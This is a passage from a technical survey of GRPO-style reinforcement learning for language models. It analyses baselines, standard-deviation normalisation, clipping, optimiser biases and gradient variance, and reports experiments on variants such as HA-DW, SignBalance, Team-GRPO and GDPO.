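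Yang and colleagues also looked for the bias in data. They chose sets of 50 prompts on which Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, had solved exactly one of eight attempts, and then sampled 128 attempts on each prompt. If the baseline of 1/8 was too high, fewer than 16 of the 128 should succeed. This happened for 24 of the 50 prompts from one dataset and 15 of the 50 from another. For prompts with exactly one failure in eight, the corresponding counts were 12 and 21. The predicted error therefore occurred on fewer than half the prompts in all four sets. This does not refute the theorem, which conditions on a mixed group rather than an exact count, but it suggests that one success in eight is weak evidence of which way the baseline is off.

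### What happens when uniform groups are replaced

The extra strength of mixed groups can matter if an algorithm discards uniform groups and samples replacements, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does through dynamic sampling. Uniform groups are common enough to make this attractive. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would be uniform.

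The effect on training depends on where the replacements come from. If the algorithm draws new prompts at random from the same pool, a hard prompt gets into the batch less often but counts for more when it does. These effects cancel, so every prompt's expected contribution grows by the same factor. If the algorithm instead redraws responses to the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, each prompt's weight is divided by its chance of producing one. For groups of eight, this multiplies the weight by 1.01 at p = 0.5, 1.76 at p = 0.1 and 12.9 at p = 0.01. Training then no longer maximises the policy's average success rate, because very hard and very easy prompts count for much more than their share.

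Bay and Yearick ran a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts that resampled uniform groups. The quarter of the prompts that were hardest at the start improved faster than under GRPO, but resampling required 3.5 times as many samples, with most of the extra ones going to very hard and very easy prompts. This may be worthwhile when hard prompts matter most, though it is a choice about what to train for rather than the correction of an error.

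### HA-DW and its gains

To counter the bias, Yang and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the policy's success rate across batches and treats a prompt as hard if its group's success rate is below C. On hard prompts it strengthens the advantages of correct answers and weakens those of wrong ones, and on easy prompts it does the reverse. It multiplies each advantage by λ · exp(±M), where M is the distance between the group's success rate and C, and λ is the same constant for every response.

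Suppose C is 0.5, λ is 1.3 and one response in a group of eight is correct. M is then 0.375, and HA-DW raises the correct answer's centred advantage from 0.875 to 1.66. If the true success rate is 0.1, that advantage should be 0.9, so HA-DW replaces an error of 0.025 with one of 0.76. The advantage of each wrong answer moves from −0.125 to −0.112, close to the true −0.1. Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable λ reduces the bias, but the suitable range depends on the prompt, and their experiments use one λ for all prompts. In practice, the method seems to be more a way of learning more from rare successes than a bias correction.

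It does improve results. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 46.5 with GRPO to 48.7 with HA-DW. Qwen3-8B-Base went from 49.6 to 52.5, and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct from 25.7 to 27.1. Over five runs of the smallest Qwen model, the gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 1.4 to 3.2 points, well beyond the variation between runs. The question is whether they come from removing the bias, and further experiments on the same model help to answer it:

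| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 46.5 |
| GRPO, 16 responses per prompt | 47.0 |
| HA-DW with λ = 1 | 47.4 |
| HA-DW with C fixed at 0.5 | 47.8 |
| HA-DW, stopped after the same number of generated tokens as GRPO | 48.0 |
| HA-DW on hard prompts only | 48.2 |
| HA-DW | 48.7 |

The second row, where p = 0.1, is the most informative. Going from 8 to 16 responses cuts the baseline's average error in mixed groups from 0.076 to 0.023. The larger groups gained only 0.5 points, compared with 2.2 for HA-DW, although removing 70% of the error should have brought much of the benefit if that error were what limited GRPO. HA-DW's gain more likely comes from the extra weight it puts on successes at hard prompts, and most of the gain remains when the algorithm applies the weights only to those prompts. Longer responses explain some of the rest, since the advantage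 over GRPO falls to 1.5 points when both methods generate 120 million tokens.

Extra weight on rare successes also has a drawback when some of those successes are false. Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards on a random subset of hard prompts during training. GRPO's average fell to 43.5 and HA-DW's to 44.1, so HA-DW's gain over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

### Clipping and positive-only training

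The cancellation depends on positive and negative errors having equal and opposite effects. Anything that treats them differently can turn noise into drift.

Clipping can keep the errors of small groups from averaging out when an algorithm takes several steps on one batch of responses. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses, so the algorithm weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its original one. PPO and GRPO leave a token with a positive advantage out of the update once this ratio exceeds a limit, typically 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below about 0.8. Suppose a token's ratio has reached 1.3, its true advantage is zero, and sampling errors make the estimate +0.2 or −0.2 equally often. The algorithm leaves out the positive estimates and uses the negative ones, so on average it lowers the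 token's probability. The same asymmetry can change a policy even when the rewards are random. Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, because every ratio is 1.

Simpler schemes cap the ratio regardless of the sign of the advantage. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that even these break the rule that a constant baseline makes no difference, because the weighted gradients no longer average to zero. If the cap applies to the ratio for the whole response, subtracting the group mean corrects this. If it applies token by token, a bias generally remains, because the weighted gradients have a small nonzero average at each position and the sum of these averages can be correlated with the reward. This bias does not depend on group size. Han and Hu's remedy is to subtract the average at each position, which an algorithm can calculate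 from the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

Training only on positive advantages breaks the cancellation more directly, because it discards the negative advantages. In a group of eight, a response half a standard deviation below average has an expected advantage of +0.016 standard deviations instead of −0.5. In a group of two, it has +0.20. These errors no longer average out, and their size depends on the group size. The response does not necessarily become more likely, because better responses get more credit and the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. In the group of eight, the average credit over all responses is 0.43, but poor and terrible responses both get almost none, so training hardly distinguishes between them.

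Dropping the negative advantages does less harm when rewards are binary. Only successes have positive advantages, and with a leave-one-out baseline the average update on each prompt still follows the gradient of the success rate p, multiplied by 1 − p. The direction is therefore right for every prompt, and harder prompts get relatively more weight.

### The optimiser between the gradient and the update

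Most training software uses the AdamW optimiser instead of adding the gradient to the parameters directly. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and takes a step proportional to the first divided by the square root of the second. Sampling errors cancel in the first average but accumulate in the second because they are squared. Noisier gradients therefore lead to smaller steps, especially for the parameters with the most noise, and the average step no longer points exactly along the gradient.

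In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) analyse ten GRPO-style methods and prove that, without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes nothing, because both parts of the fraction grow equally. This holds only if the small constant in the denominator is negligible. It usually is at PyTorch's default of 10⁻⁸, but some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵, which can be as large as the gradients. With a KL penalty, the scale of the rewards does matter, because larger rewards count for more relative to the penalty.

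This bears on the dispute over mixed groups. Yang and colleagues trained with AdamW, without a KL penalty and with groups of equal size, so the shrinkage by 7/8 that explains the shortfall for correct answers should have had almost no effect on their runs. The constant λ should also have had little effect, yet the average score was 46.5 with λ = 0.5, 48.7 with 1.3 and 47.3 with 2. This is possibly because they capped the gradient norm, and larger advantages reach the cap more often. Variation between runs may also contribute.

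Fontana and colleagues also found two errors that persist however many groups the policy samples. The first arises because AdamW has momentum. When clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, the running average of past gradients keeps moving the parameters in the old direction and can carry the policy past the clipping limit. The second affects openings shared by every response in a group. Centred advantages sum to zero, so the responses' effects on a shared opening cancel if every token has equal weight, as in Dr. GRPO. The original GRPO instead divides each response's contribution by its length. If a 100-token response has an advantage of +1 and a 400-token response has −1, each shared token gets +0.01 from the shorter response and −0.0025 from the longer one, so the opening becomes more likely merely because the better response was shorter.

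### When the reward depends on the group

The proof for leave-one-out assumes that a response does not affect its own baseline, but some rewards violate this by design. For example, a developer may reward responses for differing from the others in their group, to keep the policy from always giving the same answer. Each response then affects the others' rewards, which are used to calculate its baseline. Majority-vote labels, used in training when the correct answers are unknown, create the same dependence.

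Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what GRPO optimises when a response's reward depends on the others in its group. They split a response's influence into its own expected reward and its externality, which is the total reward the other responses are expected to get when it is in the group. The gradient of the group's total reward gives both a weight of 1. RLOO and mean-centred GRPO instead give the externality a weight of −1/(G − 1), where G is the group size, so they penalise a response for raising the others' rewards and reinforce it for lowering them.

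Suppose two responses both have quality 0.8, and the reward is the quality multiplied by 1 + 2d, where d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. The rewards within either pair are equal, so both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing about diversity. In a group of G responses, a symmetric bonus for differences between pairs keeps (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of its proper weight, which is 0 for a group of two, 1/3 for a group of four and 3/7 for a group of eight. This share approaches 1/2 as groups grow, so the bonus never gets its full weight at any group size.

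Raising the bonus can compensate in simple cases. For example, tripling it at G = 4 gives the correct average update. Raising it doesn't work at G = 2, or at any group size when the reward multiplies quality by diversity. Gao and colleagues instead propose Team-GRPO, which credits each response with G times the change it makes to the group's average reward. For rewards based on comparing pairs, this takes no extra calls to a reward model.

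They tested the theory by training Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce how people in different countries answer survey questions. The reward favoured answers that are common in the country and penalised agreement with the rest of the group. The error is the squared distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one, on questions not used in training:

| Method | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
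| Untrained model | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| GRPO (centred) | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two responses per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer and ended up much further from human opinion than the untrained model. Increasing the group size from four to eight barely helped, as the theory predicts. If sampling noise had caused the error, the larger group should have reduced it noticeably.

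In a second experiment, on open-ended requests, the reward multiplied quality by diversity to encourage varied answers. After GRPO training with groups of two, the average number of distinct answers among ten samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65, while the quality score of a single sample rose from 7.58 to 9.04. Team-GRPO gave 4.56 distinct answers and a quality score of 8.51. Evaluating the GRPO policy only on single answers would have shown the gain in quality but missed the large loss of variety.

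## What dividing by the group's standard deviation does

When GRPO divides the centred advantages by the group's standard deviation, their signs and proportions within the group stay the same. The division changes how much each group counts relative to the others, because a group whose rewards barely differ gets advantages of the same typical size as a group whose rewards differ a lot. With binary rewards, this shifts training towards the hardest and easiest prompts. With graded rewards, it can amplify noise, and in some cases it reverses the average update.

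### Right and wrong answers

Suppose n⁺ of the G responses in a group are correct and earn 1, while the other n⁻ earn 0. The mean reward is n⁺/G and the standard deviation is √(n⁺n⁻)/G. A correct response lies n⁻/G above the mean and a wrong one n⁺/G below it, so the normalised advantages are

A(correct) = √(n⁻/n⁺)  and  A(wrong) = −√(n⁺/n⁻)

Rewards of +1 and −1 lead to the same values, because normalising removes both the offset and the scale. In a group of 16 the two kinds of advantage compare as follows:

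| Correct responses | Centred, correct | Centred, wrong | Normalised, correct | Normalised, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Wang and colleagues, who raised the problem of lucky guesses, stress that a lone success counts 3.87 times as much as a success in a balanced group. Dividing by the standard deviation contributes only a factor of 2.1. The other factor of 1.9 comes from subtracting the average, which leaves an advantage of 0.94 for the lone success and 0.50 for a success in the balanced group.

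### The objective this implies

As a group grows, its standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt. The average centred update follows ∇p, the gradient of the success rate, so the average normalised update follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

Davis and Recht (2025) conclude in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO maximises the average of this arcsine over all prompts, whereas plain REINFORCE maximises the average of p. The arcsine rises with p, so the average update on each prompt still points towards a higher success rate. But the curve is steepest near p = 0 and p = 1, so GRPO puts more weight on a gain of one percentage point when the policy almost never or almost always solves the prompt.

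They also derive the exact objective for finite groups. Their formula implies the following weights on the gradient of a prompt's success rate, relative to a prompt with p = 0.5:

| Success rate | Leave-one-out, any group size | Normalised, G = 8 | Normalised, G = 64 | Normalised, unlimited group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

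In small groups the shift is modest. On a very hard prompt, nearly all learning comes from groups with a single success. That success has an advantage of √(G − 1), where G is the group size, no matter how rarely the model succeeds on the prompt. In a group of eight, the advantage is 2.6. Changing the group size therefore changes what GRPO maximises, but not what leave-one-out maximises.

Extra weight on rare successes can speed up learning. If the log-odds of the policy solving a prompt were a single adjustable parameter, the gradient of the success probability p would be p(1 − p), which is 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation reduces that gap to a factor of five, so the policy starts to improve on hard prompts sooner. Wang and colleagues credit this argument to earlier work by Mroueh and accept it for mathematics with open-ended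 answers, because when a correct answer is hard to reach by luck, a rare success usually contains a rare piece of good reasoning.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain success rate. With only one question, maximising any increasing function of p is the same problem. With many questions, a flexible enough policy that reached the optimum would answer all of them correctly whichever function it maximised. The choice matters when the policy is limited or training stops early, and they think its effect is then hard to predict. Other algorithms approximately maximise other functions. Averaging the gradients of only the correct responses corresponds to log p, which favours hard questions more strongly, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation corresponds to the log-odds.

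### Lucky guesses

A rare success deserves extra weight only if it reflects some skill. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question with four options and a group of 16 responses. A policy that guesses at random gets four right on average. If only one response is correct, the group has done worse than chance, yet GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of 3.87.

They also calculate what fraction of correct answers come from reasoning. If the policy works out the answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of k options at random, this fraction is r/(r + (1 − r)/k). With four options and r = 0.1, 31% of correct answers come from reasoning and the other 69% are guesses.

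The example overstates the effect of the division. Guessing keeps the success rate at 25% or above, and even a model that only guesses gets exactly one success in only about 5% of groups of 16. In large groups, a prompt with p = 0.25 gets just 15% more weight than one with p = 0.5. The more basic problem is that a correct guess and a reasoned solution earn the same reward, and dividing the whole group by the same number can't distinguish them.

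Guessing can also succeed on questions without listed options. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from the MATH training set by the form of their answers and classed 55.95% as bounded, which requires only that a random answer of the right form be correct at least 0.5% of the time. The chance is 4.8% for whole numbers from −10 to 10, which make up 24% of the problems, and 0.5% for the next largest class, whole numbers from −100 to 100. Always answering "2" would solve 2.69% of the problems. They also report 20.6% for choosing at random among the ten most common answers. That figure is presumably the share of problems whose answer is among those ten, since a random choice cannot do better than always giving the best of them.

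Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct response an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −n⁺/n⁻, so that the two sides still sum to zero. They compared it with other algorithms by training Qwen2.5 models on MATH with groups of 16. The averages cover eight benchmarks, with a harder set for the larger model:

| Algorithm | Average, 0.5B model | AQuA (multiple choice), 0.5B | MATH-500 (open answers), 0.5B | Average, 3B model |
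|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.04 | 30.71 | 54.20 | 41.59 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 | 25.98 | 55.60 | 42.51 |
| GRPO | 34.24 | 29.53 | 56.60 | 42.80 |
| RLOO | 34.75 | 30.71 | 55.80 | 43.05 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 35.43 | 53.60 | 43.78 |

SignBalance has the best averages but the lowest score on MATH-500. Its lead over GRPO on the multiple-choice tests lasted through most of training, although some of the tests are small. The SAT and AMC scores are multiples of 1/64 and 1/83, which suggests that gains of 6.3 and 4.8 points each amount to four questions.

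These results do not show that dividing by the standard deviation causes guessing, because Dr. GRPO and RLOO leave out that step and neither did much better than GRPO. On AQuA, Dr. GRPO had the lowest score. SignBalance also changes more than its description suggests. Its advantages in a mixed group equal the centred ones divided by the group's failure rate, so a single failure among 15 successes gets −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO. By Davis and Recht's reasoning, this puts the most weight on prompts that the policy already solves most of the time. That shift could explain the gains even if SignBalance did not reduce the credit for guesses.

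### Near-ties

Graded rewards allow a problem that binary rewards do not. Suppose a reward model scores four responses 0.499, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.501. The standard deviation is 0.0007, so the normalised advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 would give exactly the same advantages. If the four responses are equally good and the differences come from the grader, the policy trains on pure noise at full strength. Most software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 10⁻⁶ is too small to help here. (With binary rewards, a near-tie needs a grader's mistake, such as one wrong verdict in an otherwise uniform group.)

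*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every prompt's rewards a variance of 1, whether the variation comes from quality or from noise.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on two prompts, while true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The reliable shares are 0.9 and 0.2. In large groups, the centred advantages have a variance of 0.1 on the first prompt and 0.0125 on the second, so the second prompt has little influence. Noise makes up 18% of the total variance. Normalising gives both prompts equal influence and raises the share of noise to 45%. This assumes that the grader is equally noisy on every prompt. If its errors shrank in proportion to the differences in quality, near-ties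 would be as reliable as any other group and the division would do no harm.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a bound that shows what the division removes. With the true average as baseline and no division, the size of the average update on a prompt is at most

√(reward variance) × √(E‖∇ log π‖²)

If a prompt's responses all get nearly the same reward, the prompt can therefore change the policy only slightly. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the first factor, which removes this limit.

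They also show that the ratio of signal to noise in the update is at most √G times the standard deviation of the rewards divided by that of the noise. In terms of the reliable share L, this bound is √(G/(1 − L)), which is at least √G even when the rewards are pure noise. Their proof supports a tighter bound of √(GL/(1 − L)), because noise in the rewards adds nothing to the average update. For a group of eight, the tighter bound is 2.8 at L = 0.5 and 0.9 at L = 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation scales a group's signal and noise by the same factor, so it does not make an unreliable prompt less reliable, but it does harm by giving that prompt as much influence as the others.

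Researchers trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Prompts whose responses earned almost equal rewards were evidently much less useful. However, high variance does not guarantee a good signal. In another game, selecting high-variance prompts helped less as the researchers made the moves more random, and it did not help at all at 80% randomness or more.

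Li, Zhang and colleagues directly tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, and a reward model graded eight responses per prompt. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with binary rewards.

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
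| Win rate on creative writing, ArenaHard v2.0 | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers per prompt, NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Competition mathematics, one attempt | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Competition mathematics, best of 128 attempts | 53.4% | 53.4% |

Removing the division helped in the conversational runs, which used a noisy reward model, and made no difference in the mathematical runs, which used an accurate checker, as their analysis predicts. But the conversational runs also had a small KL penalty and the mathematical runs had none, so some of the improvement may come from a change in the balance between reward and penalty.

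### When every attempt fails

Near-ties can do more damage when a small bonus is added to a reward that is usually zero. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An agent received 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a bonus for predicting what it would observe next. The bonus at each step was 0.1 times the change in the agent's prediction score, so over a whole attempt it could add at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for completing the task.

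But agents often fail every attempt in a group. The task reward is then the same for all of them, and the differences come from the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions. Let s_i be the prediction score that attempt i accumulates and λ the coefficient of the bonus. If the bonus accounts for most of the spread, the normalised advantage is

λ(s_i − mean of s) / (λ · standard deviation of s) = (s_i − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

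Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's coefficient, so a smaller coefficient does not weaken the bonus's effect until the bonus is small relative to the penalty or the constant in the divisor. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 1% or less with each. Individual advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, more than normalising over four responses could produce, because the software normalised over every step of every attempt in the group, up to 200 values.

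Five versions of the training, all with a 4-billion-parameter model, separate the causes:

| Training | Success rate near the end |
|---|---|
| Division, no bonus | 49.5% |
| Division and bonus | 1.0% |
| Division and bonus, without groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Bonus, no division | 51.6% |
| Neither | 52.6% |

The collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly but used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. Wang compares this behavior to the "dark room" puzzle in philosophy, in which an agent that wants to avoid surprise could retreat to a place where nothing happens. The problem compounds because a policy that seeks predictable situations fails more often, which produces more groups in which only the bonus varies. Turning off the division after the collapse did not reverse it.

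Many of these versions were run only once, so differences of a few points mean little, but the collapse is far larger than any variation between runs. Larger groups, which give a more accurate baseline, did not prevent it either, so the baseline was not the problem. Success fell to zero after 85 steps with groups of four, 135 with groups of eight and 80 with groups of 16.

### Overconfident forecasts

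Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives noise too much weight when the rewards are nearly tied. It can also turn the average update in the wrong direction. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained language models to estimate the probability of uncertain yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome, so a model would maximise its average reward by stating the true probability. Models trained with GRPO nevertheless became highly overconfident. Those trained with PPO and RLOO were well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time. Bereket and Leskovec trace the difference to the division by the group's standard deviation.

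For example, suppose a group contains two responses that forecast an event with a true probability of 70%. One forecasts 0.7 and the other forecasts 0.9.

| | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Centred advantage of 0.9 | Normalised advantage of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens (70%) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| It does not happen (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

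The forecast of 0.9 gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it does not, so its true advantage is negative. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large. Because the event happens more often than not, GRPO then reinforces the overconfident forecast on average.

Larger groups do not fix this. When the forecasts in a group are close together, the outcome scales all the differences between their rewards by about the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor. If the event's probability is above 50%, the average update therefore favours the higher forecasts, even when all of them are too high.

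The arcsine result does not rule this out, because it applies only to rewards that take one of two values. With such rewards, the average update on every prompt points towards a higher success rate. Here the spread of the rewards depends on an outcome that all responses in the group share, so dividing by that spread gives some outcomes too little weight.

### Where the division helps

The strongest theoretical case for dividing by the standard deviation is that it adapts the step size to each prompt. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, link the spread of rewards on a prompt to the curvature of the objective there, which limits how large a step the algorithm can safely take. Under mild conditions, they prove a better bound on the speed of convergence than for REINFORCE without the division, and the improvement depends on the average standard deviation within prompts. Their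 measurements on two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K and MATH, support the link between variance and curvature. But with models of 7 billion parameters, they found no statistically significant difference in performance between the normalised and unnormalised versions. Ge and Liang explain that, under their theory, the adjustment matters only when prompts differ enough.

In *RAGEN-2*, GRPO peaked at 70.9% success on FrozenLake and Dr. GRPO at 23.2%, while the two were within a point of each other on the other three tasks. FrozenLake is a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice and earns a reward only for reaching the goal. Successes are sparse in such a game, so extra weight on rare ones should help most there. But Dr. GRPO drops the division by response length as well as the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

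Removing only the division by the standard deviation caused a clear failure in Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with four responses per prompt and a reward that was the sum of two parts. Correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and following the required format earned 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
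|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the different scales of the two rewards suggest a more specific explanation. When all four responses are equally correct, they differ only in format, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that difference to the same scale as differences in correctness. Without the division, these groups have little influence compared with groups in which correctness varies by several points. The same amplification makes near-ties dangerous, but here the small difference was real and worth learning. A larger weight on the format reward might have had the same benefit.

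GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, because normalising the sum loses information. In a group of two responses, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better response satisfies one requirement in the first group and two in the second. GDPO gives the second group advantages twice as large. It then normalises over the whole batch to keep the overall scale stable.

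Separate normalisation still enlarges small differences within each reward, so it does not protect against a misleading reward. When Wang applied a similar method to the agents with the prediction bonus and capped the bonus's contribution, the agents no longer collapsed. They completed 27.9% and 32.1% of the test tasks in two versions of the experiment, but matched agents without the bonus did better in both.

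## Gradient variance and the best group size

With leave-one-out advantages and no division by the standard deviation, the average update is correct at every group size. The group size affects only the noise, which is how far a single update lies from that average. The usual measure of noise is the mean squared error, the expected squared distance between the estimated gradient and the true one. Each training step has a limited number of responses, which the algorithm can divide among many prompts with small groups or fewer prompts with larger ones.

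### Why subtracting a baseline reduces noise

A control variate is a quantity that averages zero and is correlated with an estimate. Subtracting a suitable multiple of it reduces the estimate's noise without changing its average. In the policy gradient, the control variate is u = ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes a response more likely, which averages zero over the policy's responses. Without a baseline, one response contributes R·u to the gradient. If all rewards are positive, R·u varies closely with u, so subtracting b·u, where b is the baseline, removes much of the variation.

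The best multiple follows from a short calculation. The average of (R − b)·u does not depend on b, so minimising the variance means minimising E[(R − b)²‖u‖²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[R‖u‖²] / E[‖u‖²]

This is the average reward with each response weighted by the squared length of its u. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter developed the theory of such baselines in 2004, and Yu, Kothawade and colleagues (2025) state the formula in this form in *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage*. If reward and squared length are uncorrelated among the responses to a prompt, the weights make no difference, so the best baseline is the true average reward. Zhou and colleagues assume no such correlation when they prove that, in large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt beats the group mean.

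The assumption can fail badly, for example when a policy solves a prompt 10% of the time and its only parameter is the log-odds of success. In that case, u is 0.9 for a success and −0.1 for a failure.

| Baseline | Contribution of a success | Contribution of a failure | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 (true average) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 (best) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

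Using the true average as the baseline removes only a fifth of the variance here, while a baseline of 0.9 removes all of it. The vector u is nine times as long for a success as for a failure, so a success gets 81 times the weight in b*.

A language model has billions of parameters, and its gradients will not follow as simple a pattern as in this example, but their lengths may still be related to the rewards. Yu and colleagues justify subtracting the average reward on the grounds that u varies little when the policy is nearly deterministic. In the example, a policy with a success rate of 1% is nearly deterministic, yet the u of a success is 99 times as long as that of a failure. Zhou and colleagues point to the success of algorithms that subtract the average reward, which is evidence that it works well but not that it is the best choice. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the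 Variance*, call it a heuristic, which most algorithms use because measuring ‖u‖ for every response takes a lot of computation.

Low noise and correct signs are therefore different goals. If low-scoring responses have the longest u, b* lies below the true average. A response that scores between the two then gets a positive advantage, which counts as a sign error although the baseline behind it minimises the noise. (A baseline can also change learning in ways that variance does not measure.)

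### The gradient as an average over pairs

For one prompt and a group of G responses, the leave-one-out gradient estimate is

ĝ = (1/G) · Σ u_i · (R_i − average of the other G − 1 rewards)

The bracket is the average of the differences R_i − R_j over the other responses j, so

ĝ = 1/(G(G − 1)) · Σ u_i · (R_i − R_j), summed over all i and j that differ

Each pair of responses appears twice in this sum, once as u_i(R_i − R_j) and once as u_j(R_j − R_i). The two add up to (u_i − u_j)(R_i − R_j), and there are G(G − 1)/2 pairs. Therefore

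ĝ = the average over all pairs of ½(u_i − u_j)(R_i − R_j)

An average of this kind, over all pairs in a sample, is a U-statistic, a class of estimators that Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. Each pair alone gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, the same one a group of two would give. A group of 4 contains 6 pairs, a group of 8 contains 28, and a group of 64 contains 2,016. The noise falls more slowly than the number of pairs grows, because the pairs share responses.

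Hoeffding's theory separates the noise into two parts. Let b_i be the leave-one-out baseline of response i and μ the policy's true average reward. Since R_i − b_i = (R_i − μ) − (b_i − μ),

ĝ = (1/G) · Σ u_i(R_i − μ) − (1/G) · Σ u_i(b_i − μ)

The first sum is the oracle gradient, which an algorithm with a perfect baseline would calculate. The second sum consists of products u_i(R_j − μ) for different responses i and j. The policy samples the responses independently and each factor averages zero, so the second sum averages zero and is uncorrelated with the oracle gradient. The squared errors of the two sums therefore add. The oracle's squared error falls in proportion to 1/G, and the squared error from estimating the baseline falls in proportion to 1/(G(G − 1)). In large groups, nearly all the remaining error is the oracle's.

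Zhou and colleagues checked this with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 arithmetic questions. At G = 8, the leave-one-out gradient was nearly as accurate as the oracle's, and at 32 or 64 the two were almost indistinguishable. The gradient without a baseline had the largest error at every group size.

### The error formula and its minimum

A batch contains many prompts, and these add noise of their own. For B prompts with G responses each, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, prove that the mean squared error of the gradient is

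c1/B + c2/(BG) + c3/(BG(G − 1))

| Term | Source of the noise | What the constant measures |
|---|---|---|
| c1/B | The batch contains only some of the prompts, and different prompts call for different updates | How much the true gradients of the prompts differ |
| c2/(BG) | The responses are a random sample, which would matter even with a perfect baseline | The variance of (R − μ)·u within a prompt |
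| c3/(BG(G − 1)) | The baseline is an estimate | The mean squared length of u times the variance of the reward, plus the squared length of the prompt's true gradient, averaged over prompts |

Suppose the total number of responses, N = BG, is fixed. Replacing B by N/G and multiplying by N turns the error into

c1·G + c2 + c3/(G − 1)

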